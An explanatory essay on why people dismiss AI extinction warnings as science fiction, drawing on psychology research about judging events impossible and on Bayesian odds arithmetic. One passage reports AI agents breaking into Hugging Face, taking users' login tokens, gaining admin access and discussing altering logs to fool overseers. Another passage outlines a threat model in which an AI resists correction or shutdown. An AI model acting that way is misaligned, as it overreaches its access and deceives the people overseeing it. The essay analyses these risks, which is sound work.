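# Dismissing AI Risk as Science Fiction, and the Absurdity Heuristic

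## What people mean when they call AI risk science fiction

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies warn that future systems may escape human control and that most or all people could die as a result. A danger on that scale is usually called an existential risk. One of the most common replies is that the warning is science fiction. Audiences have watched computers turn on their makers for more than fifty years, so a similar claim sounds to them like a plot. The reply predates today's chatbots. Howard complained of "an obsession with a fictional AI apocalypse" in *Apocalyptomania*, a response to a 2017 speech by Elon Musk. According to TRT World's *Contemplating the impact*, many people have dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas about superintelligence (an AI far more able than any human) as science fiction.

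### The dispute of autumn 2026

The science fiction reply returned to the news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and explained why on X. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, dates the resignation to 8 September. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In the post, which Tom's Hardware reprinted in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

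Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), backed him within hours. Marcus (2026) reproduces Hubinger's post, which by then had 37.2 million views, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. In the post, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable" (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work.

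The best-known use of the phrase in this round of the debate came from Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. An Associated Press story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), quotes him on the extinction arguments: "I think they're sci-fi". He thought they appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking" and helped the leading laboratories recruit. In the same story, Coxon admits that he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

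Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, has used the comparison to science fiction against people who dismiss AI risk. The Romanian report *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, from Știrile ProTV, covers his remarks at a lecture series in Toronto about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents found users' login tokens, gained administrator access, set up their own forum and discussed altering activity logs so that human overseers would not think they had cheated. Christiano remarked that last summer people would have taken this for something out of a science-fiction film. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* treats the same incident as much less alarming, on the grounds that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards and the agents had picked up such tactics in training. The essay places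 the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, under "the farcical".

### The films and the core claim

People who make the comparison mostly refer to three films. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a military computer network, comes to see people as a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with machines. When the survivors are close to winning, it sends a cyborg back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

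In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter and reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. When they discuss disconnecting it, HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and switches off the life support of the crew members in hibernation. The last astronaut then shuts HAL down piece by piece. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) credits HAL with planting the idea that machines may grow too intelligent for people to control.

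*The Matrix* (1999) begins long after machines have defeated humanity. They keep people in pods as a source of energy and occupy their minds with a simulation of ordinary late twentieth-century life. A few people who have woken up fight back.

The three plots share the core claim that AI systems may become more powerful than people and act against human interests. The time travel, the pods and HAL's calm voice are story details, and a person can reject all of them without rejecting the core claim. Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, did something close to this. In a 2021 report that TRT World quotes, the group called the Terminator a "science fiction concept" that was "unlikely to become a reality in the coming decades". Yet the group also regards letting machines make life-and-death decisions as an existential risk.

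### Five arguments in one phrase

"That's science fiction" is at most half an argument, since the speaker leaves the listener to supply the rest. At least five different arguments can fill the gap. The resemblance argument is the most literal of them:

1. The warning describes events like those in science-fiction films.
2. Events like those in science-fiction films hardly ever happen.
3. So the events in the warning are improbable.

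Guerrero-Saade's "I think they're sci-fi" belongs here, as does the Stop Killer Robots sentence, which is about as pure a case as one finds in print, though its target is the cyborg and not the core claim. A person can make this argument with no knowledge of computers at all. It takes only a sense of which shelf the claim would sit on in a video shop, a habit one might call genre-matching: judging a claim by the kind of story it resembles. (The label is descriptive; psychologists do not use it as a technical term.)

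The origin argument also mentions stories, but it treats them as a cause:

1. People believe that AI may destroy humanity because stories put the idea into their heads.
2. Such stories would be popular whether or not the danger were real.
3. So the belief deserves less trust than its holders give it.

This argument draws a conclusion about the people who believe in AI risk, and what they believe could still be true. It doesn't depend on the risk resembling fiction. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) comes close to it in remarking that such tales "say more about us than they do about language models". Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, gave Stone a version that doesn't involve films. He said people who fear AI "are subconsciously recapitulating the Silicon Valley startup ethos", attributing to machines the founders' own desire for growth whatever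 the consequences. Philip Ball blames both the industry and a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. To answer any of these versions, a defender of the warning has to show that a person could reach the belief without the films or the start-up culture.

More often the complaint is that the story has a hole in the middle. This is the mechanism argument:

1. Nobody should believe a prediction of catastrophe without a credible account of how it would come about.
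2. Nobody has given such an account for extinction by AI.
3. So nobody should believe the prediction yet.

The columnist Neil Steinberg asked, "But how, exactly? What are the specifics?" (Steinberg, in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*), and then put the question to Google's Gemini. The chatbot replied that the serious scenarios generally do not look like *The Terminator* or a sudden nuclear strike. Steinberg admitted that this was what had first come to his mind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human being. He writes that he has never seen the people who issue the warnings explain this "with nuance and sophistication".

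Answering the mechanism argument requires a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm would come about. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual one. Designers cannot specify exactly what they want, so a system's goals come out slightly or badly wrong. Whatever those goals are, the system has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom named this the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that can improve itself may then quickly surpass human ability. When people notice the fault and try to correct the system or shut it down, it resists, and by then it can out-plan them. None of these steps depends on science fiction. But the chain ends with people unable to regain control, and the further step to everyone's death, which Marcus asks about, remains thinly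 argued.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tries to supply a mechanism. He told Agence France-Presse, in a story Prothom Alo ran as *Doomsday tech*, that a future AI could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack into early-warning systems and so cause a nuclear war. He added that chimpanzees, if asked how humans might wipe them out, would probably not know all the right answers. That is a fair point about the limits of foresight, but it gives a sceptic little to test. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies", makes roughly this complaint. He and his colleagues instead examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate one at a time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they could not rule extinction out, but found that anyone attempting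 it would have to overcome significant constraints. On nuclear war, Breakthrough Journal explains, the deciding factor was that there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though enough to kill hundreds of millions and perhaps billions. Whether or not one accepts these findings, the mechanism argument depends on details of this sort.

Other critics look at who is doing the warning. Stephen Messer's commentary for *Fortune* (Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*) compresses the interest argument into one line: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." At full length it runs:

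1. AI companies gain money, recruits and importance when people believe that their products could end the world.
2. Those who gain from a belief have a motive to spread it whether or not it is true.
3. So the companies' warnings are poor evidence of danger.

In his Los Angeles Times column, Michael Hiltzik calls the practice "doom-bragging" and applies the term to Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which mentions "existential risks to humanity". He allows that the company may simply have thought it prudent to disclose fears that its own chief executive had voiced. Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that the belief was "not a marketing stunt". Marcus accepts that at least some people in the companies are sincere, but he thinks a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, whatever the speakers intended.

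The evidence that talk of extinction attracts investment is weak. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. They also note that academics, philanthropists and politicians who don't share AI executives' interests signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk. Even when executives clearly have a motive to promote the risk, that is a reason to disregard their warnings, but not evidence that the warnings are false.

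The distraction argument draws a conclusion of a different kind:

1. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up what present harms need.
3. So people should talk less about extinction.

The complaint that AI risk distracts from present harms is advice about priorities, and it could be right or wrong whether or not the core claim about AI risk is true. Hiltzik names job losses and the environmental damage from data centres among the neglected harms, and Ball (2026) makes the argument in the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people who use AI to oppress and kill others. The argument's weak point is its assumption that work on future risks takes attention away from present ones. Swoboda and colleagues reply that extra investment could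 pay for work on both, so nobody has established this trade-off. The argument would be much stronger if a critic could show that a law on present harms had stalled because legislators had turned to extinction.

People rarely keep these arguments separate. In two sentences Guerrero-Saade made the resemblance argument, added the interest argument (the talk helps laboratories recruit), and with "childish style of thinking" leaned towards an argument about where the belief comes from. Marcus combines the mechanism and interest arguments, and adds that the fixation on doomsday has made real harms worse. Hiltzik opens with the Terminator films, but his column relies mainly on Vermeer's doubts about mechanism and on claims about doom-bragging, distraction and misleading metaphors that have fed the panic. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* dismisses a "Hollywood-style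 war" on the grounds that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, and that in most scenarios it stops when people cut these off. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun likewise borrowed from a film for the title of their 2019 *Scientific American* essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator", but argued from evolution. When the arguments are mixed, an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all. For example, showing that researchers do not expect cyborgs does not answer Messer, and showing that Hubinger is sincere does not explain to Steinberg how the killing would happen.

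You can sort most cases by asking whether the person would still object if no film had been made. Messer, Marcus, Vermeer and the *Live Science* writer would, because their objections concern money, missing steps, warheads and power supplies, which don't depend on films. A person who relies on resemblance alone would have no objection left. The answer for the origin argument depends on the version. Someone who traces the belief to films would have to find another cause for it or concede that people can arrive at it unaided, but Chiang's version would be unaffected. The question also works on private reactions. A reader who feels that the idea is silly, but less so once Skynet is out of the picture, has learned that the resemblance was producing the feeling.

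### Heuristics, odds and likelihood ratios

A heuristic is a quick rule of thumb for reaching a judgement on little information. Most heuristics work most of the time. A bias is the systematic error that a heuristic produces where it does not fit. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made both words common in the 1970s, described the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. People who are told that a man is shy, tidy and fond of detail guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer, overlooking how many more farmers there are.

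The absurdity heuristic reverses representativeness: a claim seems improbable because it is very unlike what usually happens, rather than probable because it closely resembles the typical case. It works well against chain letters and perpetual-motion machines. Absurdity bias is the error of applying the heuristic where it does not work, or letting it override better information. The resemblance argument uses both heuristics. The speaker notices that a warning closely resembles a film, then treats the film as a stand-in for everything that does not happen in ordinary life.

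How far such a likeness should move anyone is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent, the floor of Hubinger's estimate, is one chance for and nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. New evidence changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio: how much more often that evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. The rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem, is

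new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader thinks a warning about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being true, then notices that it sounds like *The Terminator*. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of true warnings about new technology sound like some film, and 60 per cent of false ones do. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 60, or one half. The odds that the warning is true fall from 1:9 to 1:18, which is a probability of 1 in 19, or a little over 5 per cent. If the reader thought true and false warnings sound like films equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 10 per cent, however strong the resemblance.

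## What makes an event seem absurd

People who call AI risk science fiction usually feel at once that it could not happen, and seldom estimate its probability. Psychologists have studied that feeling for nearly twenty years, mostly with questions unrelated to AI, such as whether a person could keep a zebra as a pet or live to 200. They rarely use the term "absurdity heuristic", but they have measured something much like it. People tend to reject an event as impossible when they cannot think of anything similar that has happened, even if it would break no law of nature.

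### Improbable events that children call impossible

The research began with young children, who often mistake improbable events for impossible ones. In *Improbable or Impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children and adults whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, such as eating an apple. Others were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple. A third group was odd but broke no physical law, such as having a pet zebra, growing a beard down to the toes, or drinking onion juice. Adults accepted the odd events about as readily as the ordinary ones, while children aged four to six mostly said the odd events could not happen. Eight-year-olds accepted them more often, but still much less often than adults did, according to *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a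 review of the work that followed.

The children had understood the question, because they sorted the ordinary and the impossible events just as adults did. They could also accept some unlikely events. When an experimenter showed them a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understood that a person drawing blind could pull out the red marble, a 1 in 11 chance. So a low probability does not, by itself, make an event seem impossible. Goulding and colleagues suggest that children accept the red marble partly because they can see every possible outcome and don't have to think of the rare one unaided. An AI catastrophe is more like the onion juice than the marble, because nobody can see all the possible outcomes and count them.

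Many research groups have since repeated the result, including with children in China and Iran. Changing the question also makes little difference. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked children whether anyone had ever eaten pickle-flavoured ice cream, and got much the same pattern of answers as when they asked whether anyone could. Children were somewhat more willing to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that somebody had once had one, but the answers were similar enough for the researchers to suspect that children use a single procedure for both questions. When young children say something could not happen, they mean something close to "I know of nothing like that happening".

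### Similarity to known events

If children reject an event because they don't know of a similar one, telling them about one should change their answer. Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *A Similarity Heuristic in Children's Possibility Judgments*, tested this in three experiments with 250 children. Five- and six-year-olds who had heard of one strange event, such as a person owning a pet elephant, then accepted similar ones, such as a pet zebra. In the second experiment, a related example worked better than an unrelated one. For example, hearing about a house shaped like a shoe helps with a house shaped like a coffee mug. In the third experiment, children accepted improbable events that resembled a known case, but still denied related events that were impossible.

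Explanations helped much less than examples. Goulding and colleagues describe another experiment, in which children learned how a juicer works and then judged whether a person could drink cauliflower juice. More children said yes if the lesson used pickles, but a lesson with apples made no difference. In *Beyond causality*, a dissertation covering 1,068 children, Goulding concludes that information about causes did little on its own, and that the largest gains probably came from combining it with a similar event.

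A later study, *Improbable but Possible*, qualifies this. Shtulman, Goulding and Friedman trained 128 children aged four to twelve. Each child judged 21 events (pets, ice creams and houses) before the training and 21 after it. During the training, 69 children practised looking for similar events that had really occurred, and 59 practised looking for a mechanism that could bring the event about. Both groups became more accepting, so a mechanism can help when it explains the odd event itself rather than an ordinary one. The gains applied only to the kinds of event the training had covered. The children could use a precedent or a mechanism when an adult pointed to one, but did not look for either in a new area.

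Adults know of far more precedents than children do, which may explain most of the difference in how they judge what is possible. In *Possibility Judgments May Depend on Assessments of Similarity to Known Events*, Goulding and Friedman (2021) asked American adults recruited online about 80 events: 10 ordinary, 28 improbable, 14 plausible in the future and 28 impossible. One group of 56 people rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen. A separate group of 64 rated whether they had heard of that event, or a similar one, happening in real life. Across the 80 events, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of .92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

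Much of that correlation is unsurprising, because people know of few, if any, events similar to walking through a wall, and whatever has already happened is plainly possible. The 18 ambiguous events, which most raters neither ruled out nor found thoroughly familiar, are a better test. For these, the correlation fell to .61, so similarity accounts for a little over a third of the variation in how possible they seemed. Goulding and Friedman rightly call their evidence preliminary. They excluded 183 of 303 participants for failing attention checks and similar tests, although the results barely changed when they included everyone. The averages cannot show that any one person judged an event possible because a similar one came to mind. The ratings from 1 to 5 may also measure how likely people think an event is, rather than whether they think it is possible.

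Still, some judgements are hard to explain in any other way. Most people agree that somebody could live to 120 but not to 200, yet hardly anyone could name a biological fact that rules out 200. Goulding and colleagues suggest that people do know that a few individuals have lived somewhat past 100 and nobody has come near 200.

### Picturing how it would come about

Similarity is probably not the whole explanation, because adults also accept that some things nobody has ever done are possible. Shtulman and Tong (2013) asked 146 undergraduates whether 16 extraordinary events would ever be physically possible, including a brain transplant, the revival of a person frozen for many years and the return of an extinct species. On average, the students judged 7.3 of the events possible, but individual totals ranged from 2 to 15, so adults are not equally open to unprecedented events. These figures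 come from a garbled copy of the paper posted online under the title *Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog Haidt and Dias Analysis Review* (2022).

The students also gave a reason for every answer. Students who accepted many events tended to name circumstances that would allow them, such as the patient's body not rejecting the new brain in the case of the transplant. Students who rejected many tended to cite a general principle that the event would break. Both correlations were fairly strong, at .59 and .51. This suggests that the first group considered how an event might happen, while the second looked for a reason it couldn't.

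The reasons people give after a judgment may not be what produced it, and Goulding and colleagues warn against reading these justifications as a record of how people decide. Goulding and Friedman add that no surgeon knows all the circumstances that would allow a brain transplant, so a student who judges one possible is picturing the procedure at best vaguely. The student may just find it similar to a heart transplant. In that case the brain transplant supports the similarity account after all, and the two explanations are difficult to tell apart for any event that resembles a well-known one.

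The 2026 review concludes that no existing theory is enough on its own, and proposes using three of them to explain different things. Under this proposal, young children start by calling any event they do not expect impossible, whether it breaks a law of physics or a rule of good behaviour. Known precedents then explain why a child accepts polka-dotted planes but not alligators under the bed, and knowledge of causes explains why people can change their minds when prompted to think again.

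People sometimes confuse what could not happen with what should not happen. Many young children say that a person could not lie to a parent, though they have probably done it themselves. Adults normally know better, but when experimenters made them answer quickly, they became more likely to call immoral events impossible. Time pressure did not have this effect on their judgments of ordinary or merely improbable events. The death of everyone on Earth would be terrible, so people who quickly dismiss it as impossible may partly be confusing the two. This is a guess from analogy, because immoral acts are things people choose to do, and the experiments did not ask about disasters.

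Samuel Ronfard and colleagues (2025) suggest that people reconsider a first reaction only after noticing some uncertainty about it. The timing data fit this proposal, since both children and adults take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or truly impossible ones. Its weakness, as Goulding and colleagues point out, is that someone who knows nothing about the relevant causes may feel quite certain. Confidence that an event is absurd therefore doesn't show that the person has considered how it might happen.

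### Opposite effects of a famous film

None of these psychologists set out to study warnings about AI, and none tested genre-matching, so any extension of their results to AI is conjecture. A famous film could plausibly make a warning about AI seem either more or less absurd to a listener.

How easily people can imagine an event can affect how likely they think it is. Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, led other psychologists to ask whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. John Carroll (1978) found that people asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election gave him a better chance than did people asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) then varied how hard the imagining was. They told students about a disease spreading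 on campus and asked some of them to picture catching it. The symptoms described were either familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, or vague, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who had only read about the disease, those who pictured the familiar symptoms thought themselves more likely to fall ill, and those who struggled to picture the vague ones thought themselves less likely to.

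Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can imagine the machines launching the missiles, and by Carroll's result that should make a war of that kind seem more likely. But no famous scene shows the chain of events in the usual threat model. A person who tries to picture that chain and fails may, like Sherman's students who tried to imagine an inflamed liver, end up thinking it less likely than before.

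However, imagining an event does not seem to persuade children that it could happen. When Jonathan Lane and colleagues (2016) asked six- to eight-year-olds to picture improbable events, the children often succeeded but still often denied that the events could happen. Children who explain how a person got a peacock (some said from a pet store) also continue to deny that anyone could own one. So picturing an event clearly may raise an adult's estimate of its likelihood if the adult already takes it seriously, as with an election result, but may not lead the adult to accept an outlandish event as possible.

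Fiction may also make a warning about AI seem less plausible, though the evidence for this is less direct. People appear to keep what happens in life separate from what happens in stories. Goulding found that children aged four to seven judged more events possible in stories and dreams than in real life, and accepted impossible events there only if the events were especially typical of stories or dreams. He concludes that children's beliefs about each kind of world draw partly on what they know to have occurred in it. If adults do the same, *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a precedent for what computers do in films, but it doesn't add to the real cases against which people judge a warning. The film might even count against the warning, because a claim that matches it so closely seems to belong with fiction.

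An event may seem less absurd to people who believe a similar story. In an experiment by Kathleen Corriveau and colleagues (2015), children from religious families were more likely than other children to think the hero of a fantastical tale was a real person. One such hero parted mountains with a walking stick to escape his enemies. Goulding and colleagues think the tale's similarity to the story of Moses at the Red Sea may explain this, because the difference disappeared when later researchers used tales less like scripture. The experiment does not show whether a claim becomes harder to accept when it resembles a story that everyone knows is invented, which is the central question about genre-matching.

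A simple experiment could test whether people find an AI risk less likely when it reminds them of science fiction. Researchers could give several groups the same account of an AI system escaping control, adding a reminder of *The Terminator* for one group, an equally vivid scene from no known film for another, and nothing for the rest. Everyone would then estimate how likely the account is. If the *Terminator* group gave lower estimates than the group with the unknown scene, genre-matching would have some support. If the two groups gave similar estimates, that would suggest the film has no more effect than any vivid scene. Research on how films affect attitudes towards AI is related but doesn't test this directly, because fear of AI can rise while belief in a particular claim about it falls.

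### Asking for a number and for the missing step

Someone who says that AI could never threaten humanity may mean that this is impossible, or only that it is very unlikely. Which of the two people seem to mean depends partly on the answers they can choose from. Khan and Starmans (2026), in *Not yesterday, but maybe tomorrow*, asked 240 children aged five to eight and 550 adults to classify events. Some could answer only "possible" or "impossible", while others could also choose "possible, but unlikely". People given the third answer called fewer events impossible, in every age group and for every type of event. Many children still called unlikely events impossible.

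Part of the shift away from "impossible" may be an artefact, since any middle option draws some answers away from the ends. But the shift also fits the idea that people often say "impossible" to mean "too unlikely to bother with" when they aren't given a milder answer. In conversation, nobody gives them one. "Could AI wipe us out?" is a yes-or-no question, and "that's science fiction" is a vivid way to say no.

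It helps to ask people who call a claim absurd what probability they give it, and to ask oneself the same question. Someone who gives a claim no chance at all has odds of 0 to 1, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change their mind. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise these to 100 to 999, or about 9 per cent. Few people who call the warnings absurd would refuse to be moved by any evidence, and once they see this they can usually give a rough number. Even if the number is poorly founded, people can argue about whether a given piece of evidence should raise or lower it, which they cannot do with a flat "no".

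It is also useful to ask which part of the story a reader cannot picture. The usual threat model begins with an AI whose goals are slightly wrong and ends with everyone dead. At each step, the reader can ask whether anything similar has happened and whether any known principle rules it out.

The Hugging Face break-in is a real case of AI systems working around their overseers, however much the disabled safeguards matter. Christiano remarked that it would recently have sounded like a film. The similarity account predicts this change, since events stop seeming absurd once something like them has happened. The account also suggests caution about extending the effect to less similar events. A pet elephant made a pet zebra believable to children, but not related events that were impossible. Similarly, a break-in is a precedent for worse break-ins but a poor one for the end of humanity.

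When people cannot picture how an event would happen, it helps to find out why. Sometimes they have a principle or fact in mind that others can check, such as the shortage of usable warheads that Vermeer's team cited. Sometimes they don't know enough, like Russell's chimpanzees or the child who rejects onion juice because nobody has mentioned it. Someone who says "It's too much like a film" has identified neither a fact nor a gap in their knowledge, and the coders who sorted the students' reasons in 2013 would probably have grouped this with the answers that only restate the verdict. A reader who can picture the loss of control but not the deaths that are supposed to follow has a much more specific objection, which an epidemiologist or a nuclear planner could help to test.

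## How much resemblance to fiction counts as evidence

Even if a warning about AI seems absurd mainly because it resembles a film, the resemblance could still be a good reason to doubt it. The kinds of event that science fiction depicts may come true less often than other things people predict. If so, we would only need to work out how much the resemblance should lower our estimate of the risk.

The odds rule needs two numbers to do this: the share of true predictions that fiction had already depicted, and the share of false predictions that it had. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The table starts from a 10 per cent chance that a warning is true, and its shares are illustrative, not measured.

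| True predictions that fiction had depicted | False predictions that fiction had depicted | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | about 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 | about 8% |
| 0.9% | 100% | about 1/111 | 0.1% |

With a ratio of 0.8, for example, the odds of 1 to 9 become 0.8 to 9. The probability is then 0.8 divided by 9.8, or a little over 8 per cent. With a ratio of 1.2, it is 1.2 divided by 10.2, or just under 12 per cent. Changes of this size rarely matter in practice. Someone who thinks that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe deserves a response will probably think the same of 8 per cent.

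People who call a warning science fiction usually want to drop the subject, which might be reasonable if the chance of it coming true were one in a thousand. Lowering the chance to that level from 10 per cent means cutting the odds from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 111. For resemblance to fiction to justify that, the share of false predictions that fiction has depicted must be 111 times the share of true ones. Even if fiction had depicted every false prediction anyone ever made, it would have to have depicted fewer than 1 in 100 of the true ones. If it had depicted only half of the false ones, that figure would drop to fewer than 1 in 200.

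People can also easily count the same evidence several times. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator*, *2001* and *The Matrix*, and applies a ratio of 0.8 for each, ends up near 5 per cent instead of 8. But science fiction writers borrow from one another, so once a claim resembles one film about rebellious machines, its resemblance to two more adds almost no evidence. An enthusiast who counts the three films as three successful forecasts makes the same mistake.

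### How science fiction's predictions have fared

Fiction has depicted many events before they happened. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* three decades before anyone built one. Amnuel's *Scientific and technical forecasting in futurology and science fiction literature* dates the novel to 1913, and also credits Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1887) with the shopping mall and a forerunner of the credit card. In Edward Everett Hale's novella *The Brick Moon* (1869), four friends launch a huge brick sphere into orbit with people inside. The Soviet Union launched its first Salyut space station in 1971, according to Popular Science's *7 science fiction inventions that became reality*.

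Such lists leave out the failures. The science fiction writer Amnuel chose ideas for their originality, and his list includes a 1968 proposal to pulverise Jupiter or Saturn so that people could cross the solar system by aeroplane or balloon. Isaac Asimov said that his story "Everest", in which nobody ever climbs the mountain, came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top (retold in Big Issue). Readers remember Jules Verne's trip to the Moon but tend to forget stories in which space pirates navigated by slide rule.

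Fiction has also missed a great deal. In *Where to Search For Life*, an April Fools' paper, the astrophysicist Elizabeth Stanway (2026) recommends looking for alien life in the constellations that old science fiction magazines mention most. In a serious appendix, she points out that nobody in the twentieth century imagined several classes of planet that astronomers now know, including hot Jupiters, which are gas giants orbiting very close to their stars. If nobody predicted hot Jupiters, they don't lower the share of true predictions that fiction had depicted, because that share covers only predictions somebody made.

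A share below 1 per cent is hard to believe for predictions that people did make. Stanway's joke required a search of more than 3,000 scanned files from just eight magazines, and a body of fiction that large probably contains a story about almost any broad development that people have seriously discussed. The share depends heavily on how broadly one describes the prediction. Fiction has depicted "a weapon that uses the energy of the atom", but probably not the particular design that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The core claim about AI is broad, and for broad claims both shares are probably high and close together, which puts the ratio near 1.

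Nobody seems to have counted the two shares directly. The nearest thing to a count for fiction is in a Russian online encyclopedia, where Kondrashov's *How many of Jules Verne's predictions came true?* cites unnamed experts for the claim that 64 of the 108 predictions in Verne's fiction have come true. Better studies exist, but they scored what writers claimed in essays and interviews. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to check the predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. *The track record of futurists seems fine*, his report on the results, says the firm went through 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Paul Crabtree, a retired analyst quoted in The Wilson Quarterly,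 judged about 80 per cent of the predictions in Wells's nonfiction book *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right.

A futurist's accuracy score depends heavily on who judges the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims to have been right 86 per cent of the time. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu went through the list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for that figure and judged 7 per cent of them correct.

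Even a reliable success rate would not be the number the ratio needs. It gives the share of depicted predictions that came true, whereas the ratio needs the share of true predictions that fiction had depicted. The odds rule connects the two:

likelihood ratio = odds that a prediction depicted in fiction comes true ÷ odds that comparable predictions in general come true.

If Kondrashov's figure for Verne is right, the odds in the numerator are 64 to 44, or about 1.45. If comparable predictions come true half the time, as Asimov's did, the ratio is also about 1.45, and a 10 per cent probability rises to 14 per cent. Using Heinlein's 35 per cent instead, the ratio is 2.7 and the probability rises to 23 per cent. Using Crabtree's 80 per cent for Wells, the ratio is 0.36 and the probability falls to 4 per cent. These figures should not be trusted, since they compare Verne's novels with other writers'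 essays, and different people did the scoring. Even so, they show how extreme a ratio of 1/111 is. Using Asimov's success rate, it would mean that only about one of Verne's 108 predictions had come true.

People who know the genre tend to deny that it predicts anything. Contributors to the standard reference work call the idea that it does "the most widespread false belief about sf" (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction*). A science fiction writer argues in Scientific American's *Science Fiction* that most of the genre's successful predictions happen by accident, and the novelist Ken Liu agrees in *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* (Liu (2026)) that it can't predict. Their view implies a ratio of 1, so it doesn't support the dismissal. If writers hit on true developments only by accident, they are as likely to depict something that will happen as something that won't,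 and a story's depicting something isn't evidence either way. Science fiction would lower the odds only if it were wrong more often than chance, just as you would have reason to bet against a friend's racehorses only if he did worse than picking at random.

### A film is less likely than its premise

The resemblance argument is right about the film itself. Suppose the core claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and consider five things that *The Terminator* adds to it:

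- the dangerous system is a military network;
- it attacks with nuclear weapons;
- many people survive the attack;
- it builds machines to hunt the survivors;
- the survivors come close to winning.

If each detail has a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the core claim and the details above it are true, then the chance that all five hold given the core claim is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Multiplying this by the core claim's 10 per cent chance gives the film a chance of about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 320. Including the time travel would lower it further, so anyone who says that *The Terminator* will not happen is almost certainly right.

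It is a mistake to assign this low probability to the core claim as well. The core claim's 10 per cent covers every way it could come true, and the film accounts for only 0.3 points of that. Showing that the film is nearly impossible therefore still leaves a probability of about 9.7 per cent.

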